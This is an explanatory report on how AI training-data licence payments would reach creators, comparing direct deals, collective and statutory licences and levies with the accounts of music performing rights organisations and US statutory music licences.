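# Who would capture payments under AI training data licensing

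## How a training-data payment travels from developer to creator

AI training data licensing is the sale of permission to use copyrighted works to train AI. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta train their models on very large collections of text, images and sound, much of which they gathered from the open web without permission. Since 2023 they have also signed paid contracts with news groups, magazine publishers and online platforms. Several governments are considering rules that would extend payment beyond these deals, and courts in the United States and Europe are deciding whether developers owe anything at all.

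Campaigns for payment usually invoke the creator, the person who made the work, such as an author, songwriter, performer, journalist, photographer or illustrator. Developers seldom pay that person directly. The money usually goes through intermediaries, organizations that take or control part of it. These include publishers, record labels, marketplaces, law firms and collecting societies, which license many owners' works together and share out the fees. A large payment by developers can therefore become a small one for creators, and the size of a deal is little guide to how much creators receive.

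### What the developer buys

To train a language model, a developer copies documents into a dataset, splits the text into short units called tokens, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts those tokens well. Chatbots also draw on works after training, when they answer questions. A chatbot asked about yesterday's news, for example, may search the web, fetch a dozen articles and feed them to the model to summarise, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. A training licence covers the copying into the dataset. Rights holders can separately sell permission to fetch articles and show summaries of them.

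A single contract often pays for more than the right to train. The law professor Matthew Sag, who thinks American law should allow training without a licence, doubts that any of the well-known deals is only about copyright permission for training. He reads OpenAI's contracts with the news publishers Axel Springer and News Corp as a fee for access to paywalled articles plus a licence to deliver summaries. A developer may also pay because an approved data feed is more reliable than a scraping program, which breaks whenever a website changes its layout. The reported value of a "training deal" is therefore at best an upper limit on what the developer paid for training.

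The difference between fetching a work and training on it also affects how payments can be divided. A system that fetches articles can log each one. With training, as Sag points out, current technology cannot show which works shaped an answer, or by how much. Somebody therefore has to choose a rule for dividing training payments, and who gains depends on that rule.

### Who holds the right to sell

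Copyright normally belongs first to the person who made the work. But a developer needs permission from the rights holder, meaning whoever owns or controls the copyright now, which is often a company.

Some creators transfer their copyright outright, as many songwriters do with a music publisher, and keep only what the contract promises. American law treats an employer as the author of what staff produce in their jobs ("work for hire"), so a staff reporter has no copyright claim on her newspaper's AI deal and can seek a share only through her employment contract or her union. Book authors more often keep the copyright but give a publisher the exclusive right to sell the uses listed in their contract. Contracts from before generative AI rarely mention training, so author and publisher can each believe they hold that right.

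Online platforms can sell access to content without owning the copyright, and controlling that access can be worth as much as ownership. People who post on the discussion site Reddit keep their copyright, but the terms of use give Reddit a broad, non-exclusive licence that includes the right to sublicense posts for AI training. Sag observes that Reddit cannot sue an AI company for infringing copyright in those posts, because a non-exclusive licensee has no standing to do so. Reddit has still sold access to the posts to Google and OpenAI.

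### Five payment regimes

Where the law imposes no duty to pay, developers may train on works without the owner's permission. Some still pay for paywalled archives, dependable feeds or the right to show extracts, and that money goes to whoever controls access.

Direct deals are private contracts between a developer and one large rights holder. A British Film Institute study, cited in Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, counted more than 79 of them worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025. These deals are limited to large owners because, as Sag explains, a single book or post adds almost nothing to a model, so negotiating over it costs more than it is worth. A magazine group, by contrast, can price a whole collection.

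Under a voluntary collective licence, rights holders authorise a collecting society to license all their works together, usually through a blanket licence, which covers the whole catalogue for one fee. The Swedish music society STIM announced one for AI in September 2025. Such a licence covers only owners who have joined the society, and Wolters Kluwer notes that small creators often lack the time or knowledge to join. An extended collective licence is extended by law to owners who never joined, though they can usually opt out.

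The law itself grants a statutory licence, at a rate that a public body sets or supervises. Copyright owners can't refuse the use, but they are entitled to payment. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) rejects this approach for AI training, arguing that fixed rates and terms become established in an industry and are difficult to undo. It favours letting the market develop, and using extended collective licensing only in sectors where the market fails.

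A levy is a charge fixed by law on a product or service, paid into a fund for rights holders or creators. Many European countries add one to the price of devices and blank media to compensate for private copying. Because those who pay the levy aren't buying permission to use particular works, the fund's rules determine who qualifies for the money, and lawmakers can reserve part of it for creators regardless of their contracts.

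### The chain of deductions

In all five regimes the same calculation gives what creators receive:

**creators' receipts = pool × (1 − administrative deduction) × share matched to an owner × creator's split × (1 − share kept for recoupment)**

The pool is the total that users of the works pay in, before any deduction. The administrative deduction covers the cost of running the scheme. Unmatched royalties, which belong to works whose owners the scheme cannot identify or find, are removed next. The split is the rule that divides a work's payment between the creator and the publisher or label. The last step is recoupment, in which a label or publisher that has paid a creator an advance (a sum up front against future royalties) keeps the creator's royalties until it has recovered the advance and any other costs that the contract lets it charge.

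Here is an example in which every rate is invented.

| Step | Invented rate | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | | $100 million |
| Administrative deduction | 15% | $85 million |
| Share matched to an owner | 80% | $68 million |
| Creator's split | 50% | $34 million |
| Share kept for recoupment | 25% | $25.5 million |

Creators receive about a quarter of the pool, although no single step takes more than half of what reaches it. Publishers and labels keep $42.5 million, which includes their half of the split and $8.5 million for recoupment. Administration costs $15 million, and $17 million remains unmatched.

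Because the terms multiply, a percentage change in any one of them changes the creators' total by the same percentage. Halving the scheme's administrative deduction to 7.5 per cent would raise the share left after it from 85 to 92.5 per cent and give creators another $2.25 million. Raising their split from 50 to 60 per cent would give them another $5.1 million. A route with fewer deductions can still pay creators less. Suppose a publisher sells the same $100 million licence directly, with no collecting society, unmatched works or recoupment, and passes 20 per cent to its authors. They would get $20 million, less than under the collective scheme.

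A scheme may hold unmatched money for years and then distribute it to the owners it has managed to identify, which raises total payments but sends the money to the wrong people. Recoupment pays off a debt for cash the creator has already received, so it reduces new income but is not always a loss. The size of the pool is also uncertain, because it depends on the regime and on the bargaining behind it. Developers may recover part of the cost by charging their customers higher prices, which economists call pass-through.

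The formula gives one total for all creators, but individual payments can vary widely. If 100,000 people share $25.5 million, the average payment is $255. If the top 1 per cent take half, each of those 1,000 people receives $12,750 and everyone else receives about $129. Recoupment makes the gap wider than an average rate suggests, because creators who still owe money on an advance may lose their whole payment at that step, while those who have paid theirs off lose nothing.

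Very small shares may never reach creators. Sag reports that the American songwriters' society ASCAP does not write cheques for under $100 or make direct deposits of less than $1. ASCAP knows which songs people play, but he argues that a society for language models would have no such data. It could do no better than divide the money equally among everyone who wrote anything in the training set, leaving most shares worth less than the cost of sending them. A scheme could instead pay by category of work or limit who qualifies, but either approach would mean deciding in advance whose work counts.

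### Whether developers owe anything

In the United States, the size of the payment pool depends on fair use, which permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (Shimel, 2026) summarises two June 2025 rulings in which federal judges in California sided with developers on training, on different grounds. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found training on lawfully acquired books "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair, but did not excuse the alleged downloading of millions of books from pirate libraries. Anthropic later settled that claim for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence that its models would dilute the market for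 their books, and he warned that a stronger record could lead to a different result. The authors suing Meta have since asked for permission to take the question to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

However, the first appellate ruling on AI training went against the developer. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had trained a legal search tool on material from its competitor Westlaw. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court held that copyright protected 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, and that Ross had not made fair use of them. It is unclear how far the ruling reaches. The judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative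 AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected the reasoning to be tested early in generative AI cases.

The most likely place for that test is New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined suits by authors, The New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September to decide fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. The Justice Department had already filed a statement of interest on 1 September, which sets out the government's view but does not bind the judge. It asked the court to consider separately how a developer obtained a work, how it trained on the work, and what the finished system outputs. It described training as extraordinarily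 transformative.

The government also argued that licensing could favour the richest technology companies and move money to established media organisations. Shimel, who runs a media company and opposes the filing, partly agrees, noting that News Corp can negotiate with OpenAI but a small publisher has much less leverage.

In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of data to find patterns and other information, unless the owner has opted out. Owners get nothing for this copying unless they opt out and then manage to sell a licence. Wolters Kluwer says the opt-out is widely considered inadequate because it has no standard machine-readable format and many web crawlers appear to ignore it.

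The Court of Justice is now considering whether the exception applies to generative AI, in a Hungarian web publisher's suit against Google. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who propose solutions to the court's judges, advised that, as a general rule, it does. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). It carries even less weight on training, because he considered the training questions hypothetical in this case, and Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, cautioned that some of his views on such matters were provisional.

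He was stricter about answers. He advised that a chatbot provider may infringe a press publisher's right, depending on whether the system accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall, and on whether the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. If the judges follow his advice, European payments will be mainly for answers and for works whose owners have opted out. The right at issue in the answers belongs to the publisher, so journalists would receive a share only through a further step.

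German judges have been more willing to find infringement. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports that the court found infringement both in the models' memorisation of the lyrics and in the chatbot's reproduction of them. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court saw no need to refer the mining exception to the Court of Justice because it thought the exception clearly did not apply. The ruling does not flatly contradict Szpunar, who was addressing training in general rather than lyrics that a model could reproduce. The judge ordered OpenAI to pay damages to GEMA (Euronews, 2025), so the money would go to the society before any reached songwriters. OpenAI appealed in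 early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

GEMA won again in July 2026, on most points, against the American music generator Suno. This time the Munich court applied American fair use law and found that even Suno's training in the United States infringed copyright, partly because Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to get the songs, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

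Because the law is unsettled, today's prices are a poor guide to what developers would pay if the law clearly required them to pay for training data. As the U.S. Copyright Office pointed out in 2025, some companies buy licences to avoid legal uncertainty, while others hold back because they are relying on fair use.

### Where the numbers can come from

General licences for AI training are too new to have a long public record of payments, so most values for the formula have to come from similar cases. Collecting societies publish years of accounts showing what they took in, deducted and paid out, but these mostly concern music, where plays can be counted, and seldom show what an individual creator received. Researchers can also compare how money was shared before and after changes in licensing law, though there have been few such changes, and other things in the industry changed at the same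 time. Copying levies are closer to AI licensing in that they also distribute money without tracing each use, but each national fund is the result of that country's political negotiations, so its shares may not apply elsewhere.

Private AI licensing contracts are directly relevant, but the parties keep most terms confidential, especially the share passed on to creators. The Anthropic book settlement left an unusually full court record, but it is weak evidence of how an ongoing licence would be priced or how the proceeds would be shared, because it was a single payment, supervised by a judge, that compensated owners for pirated copies. Economic models can be used to estimate things that accounts don't show, such as how much of the cost developers would pass on to their customers, but the results depend heavily on assumptions about how developers and rights holders bargain.

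## What performing rights organisations collect, deduct and pay out

A performing rights organisation (PRO) collects payments for the public performance of songs and distributes them to songwriters and music publishers. Public performance includes broadcasts, streams, concerts and music played in bars. Singers and record labels earn from recordings, which carry a separate copyright. The two largest PROs in the United States are ASCAP, which has existed since 1914, and BMI. PRS for Music operates in Britain and GEMA in Germany. People who want AI developers to pay for training data often propose a similar organisation.

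### From the blanket fee to the songwriter

A radio station or restaurant buys a blanket licence. ASCAP (2025) told the U.S. Copyright Office that its licence covers more than 20 million works. The fee depends mostly on the kind and size of the business, since neither side knows in advance which songs the buyer will play. ASCAP pools the fees, deducts its running costs, and then works out whose songs earned the rest.

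Societies can fairly easily take a full count, or census, of streaming plays because streaming services log every one. PRS for Music's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 puts the society's usage data at tens of trillions of lines. Where a full count would cost too much, societies monitor a sample of broadcasts and scale it up. For concerts, they depend on somebody sending in the list of songs. PRS ran a campaign in 2025 to get performers and venues to do so, and 14,000 people received money for live performances in its December payouts.

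Bars and restaurants usually keep no record of the songs they play. According to the explainer site HowStuffWorks, ASCAP assumes that they play songs about as often as local radio and television stations do, and divides their fees on that basis. A songwriter who performs her own songs in bars receives nothing under this rule if they are never broadcast, and depends on whatever separate scheme her society has for paying from setlists.

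Performing rights organisations (PROs) cannot pay people who have never joined one, and the fees from venues where those people perform their own songs go to somebody else. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) heard about this problem when it collected comments on PROs for Congress. The National Independent Venue Association cited an unpublished study in which the artists on stage had written 94 per cent of the songs performed in small venues, and said that many of these artists belonged to no PRO. Another group cited city surveys that put the share of local creators outside any PRO at 45 to 60 per cent. These figures need some caution because venues pay the fees and would like to pay less.

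After counting the plays, the society decides how much each one is worth. ASCAP converts performances into credits, which HowStuffWorks sets out like this:

**credits = (use weight × licensee weight × "follow the dollar" weight × time-of-day weight × general licensing allocation) + premium credits**

ASCAP's use weight is higher for a featured song than for background music or a jingle. The licensee weight reflects how important the station or service is as a source of fees. Under ASCAP's "follow the dollar" principle, money from one medium should go to the songs performed in that medium. The general licensing allocation adds the money collected from bars and restaurants. Premium credits are a bonus for songs whose radio plays pass a threshold within a quarter.

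ASCAP then calculates each owner's payment by multiplying the song's credits by the owner's share of the song and by the value of one credit. That value is the money available divided by all the credits earned, so any weight that favours one kind of song reduces what all the others earn. Suppose ASCAP has $300 million to distribute and songs have earned 100 million credits. Each credit is worth $3, and a song with 20,000 credits earns $60,000. If the board adds 10 million premium credits for hits and the money stays the same, a credit falls to about $2.73, and the same song earns $54,545 if it gets no premium.

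BMI's *Royalty Policy Manual* (2025) has separate chapters for radio, television, live concerts, satellite radio and general licensing venues. Rules also differ between societies, so the same performance can earn a different amount depending on which PRO the writer belongs to.

American PROs divide a song's earnings equally between its songwriters and its publishers. According to Aristake's guide for musicians, *How To Get All Your Music Royalties*, nobody negotiates this split, and it is the same for Taylor Swift as for a beginner. Co-writers then divide the writers' half among themselves.

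The PRO sends the writer's half directly to her, which protects it if she owes her publisher money. Suppose her song has earned $60,000 and she still owes $40,000 on an advance. The PRO pays $30,000 to her and $30,000 to the publisher. If the publisher had collected the whole $60,000, it could have set her half against the advance and sent her nothing. In the formula for creators' receipts, direct payment reduces the share kept for recoupment to zero. Many contracts also promise the writer part of the publisher's half, but the publisher can keep that part until she has paid off her advance. She can also sign away her own half, for instance as security for a loan.

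When a song is played abroad, a local society collects the royalties first. For example, GEMA licenses American songs in Germany and passes the money to the American PRO, which pays its members. CISAC (2025), the international confederation of collecting societies, counted 228 societies in 111 countries. Together they collected €13.97 billion in 2024 for music and other kinds of work.

Both the foreign society and the domestic one take deductions from royalties earned abroad. According to Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP paid out a record $1.76bn to songwriters and publishers in 2025*, ASCAP received $474 million from abroad that year and distributed $455 million for foreign performances, about 96 per cent. The foreign societies had already deducted their own costs before sending ASCAP the money. If GEMA deducted its average of 14.1 per cent and ASCAP another 4 per cent, about $82 of every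 $100 paid in Germany would remain for the writer and publisher to divide. Some societies also make deductions for cultural and social purposes.

### What the 2025 accounts add up to

ASCAP, PRS and GEMA answer to their members and publish yearly figures. The 2025 figures come from *ASCAP Posts Record-Breaking $1.945 Billion In Revenue* (Cantrell, 2026), the PRS annual report and GEMA's results announcement.

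| Society | Collected | Available to distribute | Reported cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAP | $1.945 billion | $1.759 billion | 10% |
| PRS for Music | £1.240 billion | £1.134 billion | 8.1% |
| GEMA | €1.34 billion | €1.15 billion | 14.1% |

ASCAP advertises that 90 cents of every dollar goes back to its members, who include publishers as well as songwriters. If publishers receive half of that, songwriters directly receive about 45 cents of each dollar that users pay. This is still a good result by the standards of the copyright industries, mainly because the songwriters' share doesn't pass through a publisher.

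The 10 per cent is also an average of two different rates, about 11 per cent on domestic revenue and 4 per cent on foreign revenue. Radio Ink's *ASCAP Posts Record Results For 2025 After RMLC Settlement* gives the domestic figures as $1.471 billion in revenue and $1.304 billion in distributions from performances that ASCAP licensed or administered in the United States. Both rates are rough because a year's payouts do not correspond exactly to that year's collections.

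PRS's cost ratio fell from 12.7 per cent in 2018 to 9.6 per cent in 2024, and GEMA's fell by 0.8 percentage points in 2025. PRS now charges its members 8 per cent on streaming royalties. Part of the remaining difference between the two may come from what they license, because collecting from hundreds of thousands of small events is bound to cost more than taking data from a few streaming services. GEMA earned €530 million, about 40 per cent of its income, from live and background music, and it dealt with 870,000 separate events during the year. PRS earned a quarter of its income from public performance.

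A cost ratio doesn't measure how quickly people get their money. PRS distributed £1.070 billion in 2025, £64 million less than it had available from that year's income. A society pays some of each year's collections later, so the £64 million is not a fee, but songwriters still have to wait for it. Poor data can also delay payments. Problems in early 2025 with a new ownership database, which PRS runs jointly with GEMA and the Swedish society STIM, disrupted some payments in the second quarter.

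### What an individual member receives

Most members do not receive large incomes from these totals. ASCAP's $1.759 billion averages about $1,600 for each of its 1.1 million members, including publishers. In December 2025, PRS made its largest monthly payout ever, £274.9 million to 51,500 members, an average of about £5,300 each. PRS for Music says it has more than 190,000 members, so nearly three-quarters received nothing that month, although some will have been paid in other months.

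An average also doesn't show how much goes to the most successful songs. The best evidence on the lower end comes from RadioToday's *PRS payouts rise as more music earns royalties* (2026), which reports that 4,541 writers received their first PRS payment in 2025 and shared £1.96 million. That averages about £430 each, and the total was less than 0.2 per cent of what PRS distributed. Because these writers were newcomers, the figure shows how little people receive when they first start earning royalties, but not what a typical member earns.

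The median payout and the share going to the top 1 per cent would be much more useful than the average, but neither can be calculated from totals and member counts. Members of Congress ran into the same difficulty in 2024, when they asked the Copyright Office how accurately PROs pay lesser-known artists compared with popular ones. The Office received more than 5,000 comments and replied with a summary of their views, without recommendations.

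The accounts also do not record what happens to the money after it leaves the society, such as how much of its own half a publisher passes on to its writers or keeps to recoup advances. Some songwriters have sold their future royalties to investment funds, which then receive even the "writer's share".

### Courts, votes and owners

American PROs work under unusual legal constraints, which affect how much they collect more than how they divide it. Since 1941 ASCAP and BMI have each operated under a consent decree, a court-approved settlement of an antitrust case brought by the Justice Department. The decrees require them to license any user who asks. If the two sides cannot agree on a price, a federal judge sets one in what the industry calls a rate court.

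Users like this system because ASCAP and BMI cannot threaten to withhold their songs. Songwriters and publishers told the Copyright Office that government regulation devalues their property. Both groups are describing how a user who can always get a licence has less reason to pay a high price for it. The pool is therefore probably smaller than it would be if the societies could refuse a licence.

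Two smaller PROs, SESAC and GMR, have no consent decrees. Television stations told the Office that they paid more for the same coverage after a fourth PRO entered the market with members drawn from the existing ones. The American Hotel & Lodging Association complained that an established PRO never lowers its price when part of its catalogue leaves. ASCAP replied that overall fees have risen largely because users now pay true market value for some of the rights. If so, the gain has gone to the writers whom the unregulated PROs represent. GMR has selected famous writers, whereas anyone can join ASCAP or BMI.

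Bargaining under the decrees can also increase the royalty pool. ASCAP and BMI settled with the radio industry in 2025, and BMI called the result the largest rate increase that industry had ever agreed to. Such an increase raises everyone's payments in proportion, so the split between writers and publishers stays the same.

The societies set the weights themselves. ASCAP's members elect a board of 12 writers and 12 publishers, which sets the distribution rules. PRS's council has ten of each, plus independent directors and the chief executive. Equal numbers give writers real power over how they split royalties with publishers, but voting rules favour the writers who already earn most. ASCAP gives members more votes as their royalties rise. GEMA gives a direct vote to members whose royalties have passed a threshold over several years, and the rest elect delegates.

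This may have something to do with bonuses for hits. But successful members also have influence because they can leave, and a blanket licence without their hits would be worth much less. A society with one vote per member might well choose similar weights for that reason alone.

Broadcasters founded BMI in 1939 as an alternative to ASCAP, and BMI did not seek a profit for most of its history. It adopted a for-profit model in 2022, and in November 2023 a group led by the private equity firm New Mountain Capital agreed to buy it. The sale closed in early 2024. Cantrell reports that ASCAP now describes itself as the only American PRO not owned by private equity or other outside investors.

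An owner's profit margin reduces payouts just as an administrative deduction does. On collections the size of ASCAP's, an owner who took 5 per cent would receive about $97 million a year, roughly half of it from songwriters. Those writers could still earn more if the owner's investment increased the pool by more than the margin, which was BMI's argument for the change. But the owner would take the margin every year, whether or not the pool grew. An AI licensing body would face the same choice of owner when it was set up, and its members would find it hard to reverse later.

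### Societies for books, journals and newspapers

Collective licensing of text began with photocopying. A Swedish society signed the first agreement, with the country's education ministry, in 1973, according to *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* by Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025), who work for the international federation of these societies. Schools and universities are still the biggest customers. They pay to copy chapters and articles when they do not need the whole book or journal, so the fees come on top of ordinary sales.

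Text societies know much less than PROs about how works are used. Nobody logs every chapter a teacher copies, so the societies rely on samples and on general information about the works that institutions hold. Their customers often want even less record-keeping. In *Keynote Address*, Armstrong (2025), speaking as chief executive of the American Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), said that companies interested in AI had rejected licences tied to particular uses because their projects changed too often. A licence that allows almost any use is convenient for the buyer, but it gives the society little information for dividing the fee.

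Rights holders choose whether to join CCC, and those who join can still sell the same rights themselves. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris note that some can also set their own price for each work. CCC pays royalties to these rights holders. If a publisher controls the right, the author's share depends on her publishing contract, and CCC's accounts would not show whether she received it.

Britain separates authors and publishers earlier in the process. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells the licence, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) pays authors, and Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) pays publishers. The organisations agree on each group's share because photocopying data cannot show how much of a chapter's value comes from its author and how much from its publisher. The same three bodies have launched a licence for AI training.

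The choice between these routes can affect an author's income more than any difference in fees. Suppose £100 is ready for distribution, and that the shares are as follows, though these figures are invented. If the organisations have agreed on an equal division, the author's society receives £50 and sends it to her, less its commission. If the whole £100 goes to a publisher whose contract promises her 25 per cent, she is due £25, and she may receive nothing while the publisher is still recovering her advance. By comparison, Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* reports that PLS keeps a little over 5 per cent of the money it handles. The CLA has its own expenses on top of that commission.

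### Whether the model works for AI training

Performing rights organisations have shown that one organisation can license millions of works and pay the owners about 90 per cent of what it collects. Critics of an equivalent for AI doubt that it could find the owners or decide what to pay them.

The Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson assessed collective licensing in a 2026 article for the journal *PNAS*. Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026), in *At the boundary*, summarise her article as a warning about prohibitive transaction costs and unresolved economic and practical questions. Samuelson finds that large publishers may be able to negotiate licences, but that even collective licensing is infeasible for individual authors without some intervention.

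Gervais and Finlay (2026) draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same costs in *Collective Management*, which CCC published some months before Samuelson's article. They argue that collecting societies exist because individual bargaining is too expensive, and that a developer training on millions of books could buy one licence from a society that represents authors and publishers. They add that waiting for the courts will not help much because rulings in different countries are likely to conflict.

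High transaction costs are a reason to have a collecting society, but a society does not eliminate them. PRS's running costs are about £530 a year per member, which is more than the average newcomer earned from it in 2025. ASCAP's are about $170. Much of this pays for negotiating licences and processing plays, so an additional member costs far less than the average. Still, a training scheme would need a much lower average, because 10 million payees at ASCAP's average would cost $1.7 billion a year.

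A new society would also need permission from the owners. Gervais and Finlay accept that existing societies will probably need clearer mandates for AI, and Sag doubts that CCC has the permission it needs for its AI licences. Armstrong, who runs CCC, says designing a new collective licence takes a year or more and new ventures often disappear within two years because the work is so complicated.

Dividing the money is the harder problem. Sag objects that a collecting society for language models would have no equivalent of a performing rights organisation's record of plays, so it would have to divide the money equally. He compares such a scheme to a tax or the sale of indulgences.

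Dividing a licence fee equally by token would pay very little for each work. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, as much text as The New York Times would produce in about 316,000 years. If a developer paid $100 million for a corpus of that size and the society divided it by the token, a year of the Times would earn about $316. A book of 100,000 words, or some 130,000 tokens, would earn 87 cents, which is less than ASCAP's minimum for a direct deposit. A large publisher with thousands of titles could collect a sum worth sending, but most individual authors could not.

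But Sag overstates the contrast with music. PROs distribute plenty of money without any record of use. ASCAP divides restaurant fees according to radio play, and text societies pay out for photocopies that nobody counted. ASCAP's weights for type of use and time of day, and its premiums for hits, are decisions about value and would remain so even if the count were perfect. A society collecting AI licence fees could likewise pay according to book sales or library loans.

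Distribution would be harder to justify for AI training than for music. Radio play is a reasonable guide to what a bar plays, because both follow popular taste, but there is no similar reason to think a bestseller contributes more to a model than an obscure manual does. Paying by sales would mainly reproduce the existing inequality among authors, and paying by amount of text would reward whoever published the most. Since neither rule could be checked against actual use, the result would depend on who sat on the distributing organisation's board. ASCAP's equal representation of writers and publishers may therefore be more worth copying than its formula.

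Gervais and Finlay say that societies will have to adapt their databases to "track and allocate uses by LLMs", but they do not really answer Sag's objection that this capability does not exist. Their case is stronger for systems that fetch an article to answer a question, because a society can count those fetches much as it counts streams. Rightsholders can also license text through private contracts. Smith (2025), in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, thinks it is too early for any standard model and favours experimenting with such contracts.

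*What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes paying music owners according to attribution, an estimate of how much their work contributed to what a model generates. It argues that existing licences set flat fees for a catalogue or genre, which are no higher for more useful works and don't grow with the developer's revenue. The paper tests how informative attribution scores are in music models. To keep the problem manageable, it proposes estimating influence for whole catalogues rather than individual songs. The "creator" who owns a catalogue can be a record label, in which case an accurate score would determine how much the label receives, but the musician's share would still depend on her contract.

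## American statutory licences for music and the rules that divided the money

ASCAP's writers and publishers make their own rules for sharing what they collect, but under a statutory licence Congress can make the rules. It has done so for American music in two different ways. Under Section 115 of the Copyright Act, which covers the copying of songs, the money goes to whoever owns the song. Section 114, which covers recordings played on digital radio, reserves half the money for performers. A nonprofit called SoundExchange pays most of that half directly to the featured artists.

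Both licences can apply to the same track because the song and the recording carry separate copyrights, as Copyright Royalty Judge Steve Ruwe (2025) explains in *Past and Present Copyright Tribunals for Setting Royalties in the United States*. The three largest music companies own many copyrights of each kind. Much the same industry therefore worked under both sets of rules, which makes the two licences useful to compare.

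### Two cents a song

In 1908 the Supreme Court held that piano rolls and phonograph records were not copies of the songs on them, because people could not "see and read" the music. Congress overrode the decision in 1909 by giving songwriters a right over mechanical reproduction, which the industry still calls the mechanical right. But Congress also feared that one piano-roll maker would buy up the popular songs, so it let anyone record a song for two cents a copy once the owner had allowed somebody else to record it.

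The price stayed at two cents until 1978, when the Copyright Act of 1976 took effect and raised it to 2.75 cents. By then, American consumer prices were about 6.6 times their level in 1913, when the index starts. Two cents had lost roughly 85 per cent of its purchasing power since that year, and the rate would have had to reach about 13 cents to keep its value. Songwriters' incomes did not fall nearly that much, because record sales grew enormously, and nobody knows what price they would have negotiated without the licence. Still, inflation reduced the real price almost every year without a vote, and record companies had no reason to ask Congress for a new one.

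Something similar happened on a smaller scale when the rate for CDs, vinyl and downloads stayed at 9.1 cents from 2006 to 2022, while consumer prices rose by almost half. The rate went up to 12 cents for 2023, this time with a yearly adjustment for inflation.

A statutory rate is also a ceiling on private bargains. A label that can always get a song for 12 cents won't agree to pay 13, but a songwriter can agree to take less. When labels signed singers who wrote their own material, they therefore included a "controlled composition" clause, which typically paid three-quarters of the statutory rate, often for no more than ten songs per album. At a statutory rate of 12 cents, a 12-song album would earn $1.44 in mechanical royalties without the clause, but only 90 cents under a clause with both limits.

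Congress eventually overrode these clauses for digital copies, but they still apply to CDs and vinyl. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the statutory rate replaces a lower rate in a singer-songwriter's recording contract when the song is distributed digitally, except in contracts signed by 22 June 1995 and some that the artist signs after making the recording. In *The Statutory Overriding of Controlled Composition Clauses*, Gonzalez (2001) advised labels and publishers to review their contracts as the major labels began to sell downloads. A law that set a price for AI training but did not override contracts would leave the same gap, because a publisher could write a smaller share for authors into its next standard contract.

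Some rights holders object to any compulsory price for training. In *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing*, Kaufman (2025), an executive at the Copyright Clearance Center, accepts compulsory licences only where a market has failed. Kaufman quotes the copyright advocate Neil Turkewitz, who argues that these licences may suit secondary uses of a work, but that a training licence could use up the work's entire value in a single sale. The history of section 115 partly undercuts this argument, because the licence covered recording, a central use of a popular song, for more than a century. But it also shows how much a bad price can cost when the use is central.

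### Judges who estimate a market price

Since 1978 Congress has left adjusting rates to specialist bodies. At first, five commissioners appointed by the President did the work. Congress cut their number to three in 1990, and in 1993 it replaced them with temporary panels of arbitrators. The arbitrators charged between $200 and $400 an hour, and when a panel divided royalties, its fees came out of those royalties. Since 2005 three judges have sat as the Copyright Royalty Board. One must know copyright law well and another must know economics.

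The Board usually sets rates for five years at a time. Each case starts with three months of voluntary negotiation, and the judges can apply a settlement to everyone who uses the licence. If the parties don't settle, the judges must estimate what a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed. For digital uses of songs, the evidence includes whether a service replaces other sales, how much creative work and capital each side contributes, and how much risk each takes.

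Finding a market to imitate is difficult because owners who negotiate privately know the buyer can fall back on the statutory licence, so the prices they accept already reflect it. Judges setting a rate for AI training would probably turn to the private deals signed since 2023. Those prices are an uncertain guide too, because they reflect doubts about fair use and often cover more than training.

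For streaming, the Copyright Royalty Judges set the total a service owed for songs from 2018 to 2022 as a percentage of its revenue or a percentage of its spending on content, whichever was greater. The revenue percentage rose in steps from 11.4 to 15.1 per cent. One of the three judges dissented. A percentage needs no inflation adjustment because the payment grows with the service's prices and subscriber numbers.

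A royalty set as a percentage of revenue requires a definition of revenue. Services reported $1.072 billion in mechanical royalties for 2023 but $943.5 million for 2025, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of the Mechanical Licensing Collective (The MLC), the nonprofit that collects them. One likely cause is that in 2024 Spotify began treating its main subscription as a bundle of music and audiobooks, which reduced the revenue it counted as coming from music. An AI developer whose model comes as part of an office suite or a search engine would have even more room to argue about which revenue counts.

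Rate cases can also be slow. The rates for 2018 to 2022 did not become final until August 2023, after the period had ended. Services had paid for 2021 and 2022 at older rates, and the MLC began processing the corrections only in September 2024. Rightsholders therefore waited more than three and a half years for the full royalty on a stream from January 2021.

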